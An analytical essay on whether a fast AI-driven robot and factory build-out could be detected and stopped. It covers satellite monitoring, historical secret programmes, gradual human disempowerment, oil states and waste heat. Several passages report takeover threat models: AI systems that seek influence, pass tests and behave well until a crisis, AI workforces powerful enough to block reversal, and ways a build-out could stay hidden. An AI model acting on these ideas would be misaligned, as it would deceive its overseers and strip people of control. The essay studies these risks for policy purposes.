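Denain and Rivière estimate that an industry making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory floor, which is roughly ten square kilometres, or three times the area of New York's Central Park. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, a year's output would be worth $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP.

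Denain and Rivière equate this floor space with 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, but 11 would be enough, because Tesla puts that plant's factory floor at over 10 million square feet (Teslarati, 2022). At 2,000 builders per plant, construction would take 22,000 people instead of 40,000. Their estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff looks low. The Texas plant employed about 20,000 people in 2023, so 11 like it would employ about 220,000. Robots might eventually do most of these jobs, but the first factories would have to hire enough people for local residents to notice.

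The table lists the signs such an industry would leave. The entries on images, heat and substations draw on two guides to tracking data centres, Epoch AI's *Methodology* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The other timings are rough and vary by country.

| Sign | Who can see it | How soon | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | Anyone, in free satellite images | Days to weeks | The future use is often unclear |
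| Buildings | Anyone, though a sharp new image can cost thousands of dollars | Weeks | Floor area does not reveal output |
| Heat | Governments and buyers of thermal images | Once the plant runs | Assembly plants give off much less heat than data centres |
| Power lines and substations | Anyone with sharp images | Months before the plant opens | Equipment may serve a neighbour, or be indoors |
| Electricity use | Grid companies, later the public | Hours for the grid company, months for the public | On-site generators may not appear in the figures |
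| Imports of machine tools and metals | Suppliers and customs offices, later the public | One to two months | Home-made machines leave no trace |
| Hiring | Job seekers and local residents | Before the plant opens | Automated plants hire few people |
| Company filings | Investors | Up to three months after the spending | Private and state-owned firms publish little |

Suppliers would probably notice a large build-out first. Making ten million humanoids a year would take 60 million planetary gear reducers, 20 times current world output, and gear makers would have to order new machinery long before the robots appeared. Japan's machine-tool builders publish their total orders within about two weeks of the end of each month, so some of this demand would quickly become public. A build-out would be less visible in trade figures if the country made its own gears and machine tools.

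A government could hide much of the early industry among ordinary activity. Chinese builders complete several hundred million square metres of factory buildings in a typical year, so ten million more would not stand out. On Binder's figures, the servers controlling 10 million robots would draw about 3.75 gigawatts. That is well below the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates American AI data centres will need by late 2027. The mines, smelters and power plants of an industry that kept doubling would be much harder to hide, because their output would soon exceed any plausible civilian use.

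### What satellite images have revealed

The best evidence on detection comes from data centres. Epoch AI looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories. It then estimates a site's power use from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in the permit.

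Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts.

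Satellite images can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement, and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

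Finding an unannounced site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%). The database deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, which explains some of the gap, but small sites are also easy to miss. Analysts usually start from a news report or company announcement. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find unless analysts already know where to look. Robot factories would be even harder to find, because they need no distinctive cooling equipment.

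The Chinese missile silos that private analysts found in 2021 are better evidence about secret sites. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) describes how Eveleth spotted about 120 of them under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. They were spread over 700 square miles, and each high-resolution satellite image covers only about 30 square miles, so the discovery depended on coarser, near-daily images of the whole area. These had three-metre pixels, just sharp enough to show the distinctive shelters over the silos, which analysts already knew from a Chinese training site.

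Work on the missile silo field at Yumen began in March 2020, about 15 months before its discovery became public, although most of the building took place in the last few of those months. An industry that doubled every year would grow 2.4-fold in 15 months. Analysts found the next field, near Hami, sooner after work began. Construction there started in March 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, and the federation announced its discovery in late July.

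Governments may know about a large build-out much earlier than the public. After these two finds, the head of US Strategic Command suggested that people who enjoy looking at satellite images of China keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. A third field became public that August.

Satellites can also measure economic activity across a whole country. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) used images of lights at night to improve estimates of economic growth. In their data, a 10% increase in a country's light predicts about 3% more output. For countries with the worst statistics, they give roughly equal weight to lights and official figures, and the resulting growth estimates differ from the official ones by up to three percentage points a year.

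But night lights would be a poor guide to a robot build-out. They track output partly because people need light for almost everything they consume in the evening, while an automated factory could keep most of its lamps off. Electricity use would be more informative. Henderson and colleagues note that until 2005 the Federal Reserve based its monthly index of industrial production partly on a survey of electricity deliveries to industry.

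### Industries that stayed secret

Before satellites, governments hid large programmes for years. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or submarines. In the 1920s the German army trained pilots and tested tanks in the Soviet Union, while a front company in the Netherlands kept submarine designers at work. After Hitler took power in 1933, the government paid arms makers with bills drawn on a shell company, which kept much of the spending out of the published budget. Aircraft output rose from fewer than 400 planes in 1933 to more than 3,000 in 1935.

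This secrecy hid the details of German rearmament better than the fact of it. The Manchester Guardian exposed the German army's links with the Soviet Union in 1926, and British intelligence followed the growth of the aircraft industry, though with large errors. In March 1935 Hitler announced the air force openly. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany submarines and a navy of up to 35% of British tonnage. By then the obstacle to stopping Germany was more a lack of will than a lack of information.

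The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet it kept its purpose secret from Germany and Japan until 1945. Managers told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and newspapers agreed not to write about atomic energy. The project's sites also stood out less because the country was full of other war plants. But the Soviet Union had spies among the scientists, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that an American bomb programme existed because physics journals had stopped publishing fission research.

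Epoch AI argues that a very large data centre would be much harder to keep secret, because it needs huge outdoor cooling equipment and thousands of builders from many different firms. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. The Manhattan Project was also small compared with an industrial explosion, taking about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. Satellites would probably have revealed its enormous plants, but perhaps not their purpose.

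### Seeing, understanding and acting

A robot build-out could proceed with little secrecy because much of it would look like ordinary commerce. The world's car plants have about eight times the floor space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year, so car makers could reach that output without building new assembly plants. Satellite images would therefore show no new assembly plants, but buyers would notice 11 million fewer cars for sale. The companies would probably announce the change themselves to attract customers and investors.

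Even people who watch a site closely can misjudge it. In March 2026 an observer saw land being cleared beside Tesla's Texas plant, and others guessed that it was for a 2-million-square-foot chip factory called the Terafab. Elon Musk then said the Terafab could span 100 million square feet, according to EVwire's *Everyone was wrong about the Tesla Terafab's actual size* (2026), and the Texas site turned out to be for a smaller facility.

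The purpose of a build-out is harder to establish than its size. Lewis thinks China may have built more silos than it has missiles, so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit, while Eveleth takes no position. Months after the discoveries, China had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were for missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The purpose of robots would be even harder to establish, because a humanoid that loads parts in a factory could also load ammunition, and photographs would not show a change of software.

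Images sometimes lead to action. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October shows 12. The photographs were effective because people could compare them with a legal limit. No treaty limits how many robots a country may build, so even an accurate count would not oblige any government to respond.

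### How much warning there would be

If an automated sector made up 1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would match the rest of the economy in a little under seven years. The table gives the time remaining for other starting shares and doubling times, assuming the rest of the economy stays the same size.

| Sector's share at discovery | Doublings left | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
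|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 4.2 | 8.5 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 3.2 | 6.3 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |

Some of that time would pass before anyone acted. Suppose the sector reaches 1% of the economy, analysts take 15 months to notice, governments spend a year debating what it means, and new rules take two years to take effect. By then the sector would make up 16% of the economy and would be less than two and a half years from being as large as the rest of the economy.

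GDP statistics would be slow to show a large build-out. If its output started at 1% of GDP and doubled every year, it would add only about one percentage point to economic growth in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Errors in many countries' statistics are large enough to hide the first year's increase. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of two editions of a standard international dataset, published four years apart, in which a country's average annual growth rate typically differed by about one percentage point between editions.

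Reacting to every small, fast-growing industry would cause many false alarms. Production of humanoid robots is growing fast, but most of them do no factory work, and Chinese solar manufacturing boomed until it ran short of buyers. Evidence that robots were building factories or making parts for more robots would be a much better reason for alarm than fast growth alone.

### Does visibility make the expansion safer?

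One reassuring argument is that AI systems will need people until they control a large physical industry. In an exchange with Lee on self-sufficient AI, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, so an AI that wiped out humanity would also destroy what keeps it running. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how the number of people needed falls. Once it reached the thousands or hundreds, a small group of people, coerced or willing, might be enough to keep an AI running after a takeover.

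Lee would watch sales of humanoid robots in particular. He expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, such as mending cables in crawl spaces or keeping a mine in Chile running. Low sales of humanoids to companies would suggest that AI still needed people. A build-out in which robots gradually took over the remaining tasks would give governments years to test AI systems, set limits or halt construction.

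But AI could gain power in ways that leave few visible signs. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so it would not need a large robot industry. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Factories in such a society might look much like today's from above.

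The opposing argument is that people would see the build-out and welcome it. Forethought describes huge incentives to expand, including an end to hunger, material comfort for everyone and new weapons that rival states would compete to develop. It also warns that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. If each new factory were profitable and popular, people could gradually lose influence without any single event alarming them.

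Stopping a build-out would also become more expensive as governments waited for clearer evidence of it. Closing a sector that produced 1% of output would cost about 1% of output, while closing one that produced half would cost at least half and might also shut down power plants and weapons factories that the country relied on.

German rearmament supports the more pessimistic argument, since other governments knew about it and did not stop it. The Memphis turbines are a more hopeful case, but the stakes were far smaller and a limit already existed. Visibility would be more useful if governments agreed in advance on thresholds, such as a number of working humanoids or a share of mines and power plants that run without people, and on what they would do when an industry crossed them.

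## Slow transitions in which harm builds up over decades

A build-out spread over several decades would give governments much longer to notice it and agree on limits, but the extra time helps only if they can still change course once they decide to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost their influence over where society is heading, with no realistic way to get it back. Several researchers argue that this could happen gradually, without a sudden takeover. Dependence on machines doesn't have to lead to it, since people already depend on power stations and still control them.

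### How people could gradually lose control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure soon afterwards. A police force can test which methods reduce reported crime more easily than which ones prevent crime. AI would make institutions much better at hitting measurable targets, so the gap between the targets and what people want would widen. Police might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice these problems and correct the targets. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct without the help of other AI systems, which would have flawed targets of their own.

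Christiano also worries that training could produce AI systems that seek influence. Being useful is a good way to gain influence, so these systems would pass most tests. They might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems.

The essay gives no time span, and Christiano did not have decades in mind. In the comments, he guessed that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went wrong. Shulman replied that even this in-between state would probably not last. If AI systems were still fairly trustworthy, people would use them to undo the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control of everything else. Christiano also thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe. His account suggests that failure could begin without an obvious break, but it gives little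 support for a long decline.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms do best by making things that people want. If AI did the work, the pressure to serve people would weaken.

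Competition drives the process, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did the same would fall behind other countries. People's loss of influence would also spread, since companies that grew rich from automation could lobby for rules that allowed more of it.

People might feel better off for a long time. Suppose they start by consuming 80% of output, and their consumption grows by 3% a year while total output grows by 5%. After 50 years they consume more than four times as much, but their share of output has fallen to 31%. If output doubled every year and their consumption grew by 10% a year, their share would fall to 0.2% in ten years. A small share of a huge economy could still provide a very good life. But whoever controlled the rest could outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people would have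 little power to object.

Kulveit and colleagues do not say how many years this would take. Their premise that being needed protects people holds only if those people can withhold their work, leave or fight back. Plantation owners, for example, depended completely on the labour of enslaved people and still treated them with extreme cruelty.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing that trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Robots and software replace nearly all their workers within a few years. Cheap goods keep the public content, and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Industry eventually uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Critch thinks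 competition would lead to this result whichever company or job was automated first.

The companies' owners also need water and air, so if AI systems obeyed them, they could order the machines to leave enough of both. Critch argues in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that some people wouldn't give that order. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy that abandons humanity, out of selfishness, short-sightedness or a belief that AI should succeed us. They would grow more powerful as the economy changed. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of AI developers.

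Critch distinguishes a "machine economy" of mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight from a "human economy" that includes health care, farming and education. The machine economy largely matches the industries that dominate Binder's fastest-growing economy. An economy run purely for growth would therefore make very little for people, whose living standards would depend on the economy's owners choosing slower growth.

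Critch puts the chance of extinction through this process at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of an early AGI. He thinks the decisive period would most likely be 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, not model outputs, and they assume that AGI will very probably arrive before 2030. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* replied that most people with economic or political power would strongly oppose extinction, and that AGI, if it existed for years beforehand, could help them recognise the danger and agree on a response. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity would slowly let itself die out, but it is less reassuring about the possibility that people lose influence while remaining comfortable.

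### States that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Binder argues that the same change could make governments less dependent on the public. Rulers have long needed people to pay taxes and fight, which has given the public some power over them. Automated industry could supply the money and weapons instead. Binder compares citizens to horses, which engines replaced on farms and in armies. He warns that every state could come to resemble a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the public.

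He cites no research for this comparison, and political scientists disagree about how oil affects government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He found signs that their governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce demands for democracy, and that they spent more on security forces.

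In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the view that dependence on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo tracked each country in their study over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic.

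*The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If this explains the timing, automated industry would have the same effect mainly where the state collected most of the profits.

A field experiment supports the link between taxes and political participation. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property-tax campaign that the government of Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, introduced in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit evaluations of the government. The effect is modest and was measured in one city, but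 it fits the idea that people who pay taxes expect a say in return.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. Most of the evidence for harm comes from autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it doesn't show that established democracies would collapse if they stopped needing taxpayers.

Oil wealth also doesn't have to leave citizens poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, as it says most Venezuelans do. In Qatar, foreigners do nearly all private-sector work, while citizens receive free health care and often have well-paid government jobs, but they can't vote their ruler out. Qatar may be a better picture of a comfortable automated state than Venezuela is.

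The oil comparison is too mild in one respect, because oil states still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's revenue. In February 1979 his army declared itself neutral, and the government fell. If the oil fields had been automated and the soldiers had been robots, the protesters would have had neither the strikes nor the army's neutrality to help them.

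### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

Workers can also lose out for decades when growth is slow. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, or little more than 0.6% a year, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits took a growing share of national income, and people could spend their whole working lives in industry with hardly any improvement in their pay.

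City life also became more dangerous. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy at birth in Britain's largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s.

Other historians dispute the wage figures. Gregory Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209–2004* (2005) found that builders' real wages rose considerably faster than in the series Allen relies on, largely because Clark measured prices differently. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts accepts that living standards lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with the value of what workers made, but the things they bought, such as food and housing, rose in price relative to manufactured goods. Crafts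 attributes workers' hardship less to automation than to modest productivity growth and expensive necessities.

The stagnation ended around the middle of the century. Allen estimates that real wages rose 123% between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker. He thinks high profits paid for investment until there was enough capital to raise demand for labour. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise new industries such as railways, which created jobs, and the unions and wider voting rights that helped workers claim a larger share of the gains.

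All these improvements relied on employers needing workers. Under full automation, investment would produce more robots to compete with people, and a strike would not stop a factory. Wages could also be misleading beforehand. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people still do some essential tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

### Waste heat and carbon

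Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. People use about 18 terawatts, or 0.035 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. If energy use rose a hundredfold, this would become 3.5 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. The waste heat would therefore cause almost as much warming, although the oceans would delay part of it for decades.

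A hundredfold rise in energy use takes 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years if energy use doubled every year. One more year would bring the heat to 7 watts per square metre. At 3% annual growth, the hundredfold rise would take about 150 years.

The heat would be far more intense near industry. If all of it came from 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of China, it would average 350 watts per square metre there, roughly twice the average sunlight reaching the ground.

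Waste heat matters most if the energy comes from nuclear fission or fusion, because with fossil fuels, carbon dioxide is a much bigger problem. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira (2015) calculated that the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil or gas traps more heat within a few months than the fire released. The carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, while machines stop giving off waste heat as soon as people switch them off.

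Most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected into space. Suppose that desert sand reflects 30% of sunlight, a panel reflects 10%, and the panel turns 25% into electricity. Each watt of electricity then takes four watts of sunlight, of which the panel absorbs 0.8 watts more than the sand would. On darker farmland that reflects 15%, the extra heat is only 0.2 watts. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the heat from using the electricity.

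Land would limit solar power on this scale before heat did. Supplying a hundred times today's energy with Binder's solar design would take about 68 million square kilometres of panels, nearly half the world's land.

Slower growth can cause more warming, because an economy that takes longer to reach a given size emits more carbon dioxide along the way. Suppose an economy runs on today's mix of fossil fuels until it is eight times its present size, then switches to clean energy. If it doubles every year, it emits about ten years' worth of today's carbon dioxide before the switch. If it grows by 3% a year, it takes 70 years and emits about 235 years' worth. By the IPCC's rule of thumb for carbon dioxide, the faster path would add roughly 0.2°C of warming and the slower one roughly 4°C. The slower economy could reduce this warming by switching earlier, and it would have decades in which to do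 so.

### Does slow change leave enough time to respond?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would react long before a gradual decline was complete. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out political movements and conflicts that could reverse the trend.

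The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it often moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. But Jedlička is right that the outcome of such struggles is hard to predict. He also expects that the mere prospect of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict.

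Governments have limited some slow-building environmental harms and failed to limit others. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Only a few companies made the gases, and substitutes were available. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than they were then. Countries kept burning coal, oil and gas for the short-term benefits, despite more than thirty years of warnings. Automated industry would resemble fossil fuels more than ozone-destroying gases, because almost every country would profit from it.

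People could also protect themselves by owning the machines. Dividends would replace their wages, and as owners they could still control what the machines do. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that shares are much less evenly spread than the ability to work. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

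Public funds could spread ownership more widely. Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor cut the payment by half, to about $1,000, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Voters then elected a successor who promised to restore the full payment, although the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula required. Alaskans could at least punish politicians for the cut, which a population without effective votes could not do.

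Ownership might not preserve influence forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who consumed much of their income would also fall behind those who reinvested it.

Waiting also makes the change harder to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. He said that if the AI workers didn't want people to reverse the change, they would be powerful enough to prevent it. By then people would also have no one else to do the work. This danger depends on how much work people have handed over, so a slow transition only postpones it.

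### How speed changes the harms and the remedies

The table compares an economy that doubles every year with one that grows by 3% a year. It assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

| | Doubling every year | Growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between elections four years apart | 16-fold | 13% |
| Growth in 13 years, the time from the ozone warning to the treaty | 8,000-fold | 47% |
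| Time for output to rise 46%, as output per worker did during Allen's wage stagnation | 7 months | 13 years |
| Time until waste heat is a hundred times today's | under 7 years | about 150 years |
| Carbon dioxide emitted before the economy is eight times larger | 10 years' worth | 235 years' worth |

If output doubled every year, as in the first column, ordinary politics could not keep up. A law that took two years to pass would apply to an economy four times as large as when it was drafted. Redistribution would soon be easier to afford, because after four years a 10% tax on output would raise more than all of today's output. The difficulty would be passing the tax before the owners of the new industry became strong enough to block it.

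With slow growth, the same tax would raise only about 11% of today's output after four years. Job losses would also tend to hit one occupation at a time, so the people affected would have fewer allies than if millions lost their jobs at once. But governments could build up public funds over decades, and voters could demand legal limits on robot police and soldiers while the state still needed human ones.

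A slow transition could also precede a fast one. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that machines may take longer to replace people in manual work than in mental work. AI might then spend years taking over the work of offices, government departments and newsrooms before robots could run factories. If people lost influence during those years, they would have less say over industry just as it began to grow quickly. Taxes on automated industry, a public stake in it and control over armed robots would all be easier to settle before that growth began.
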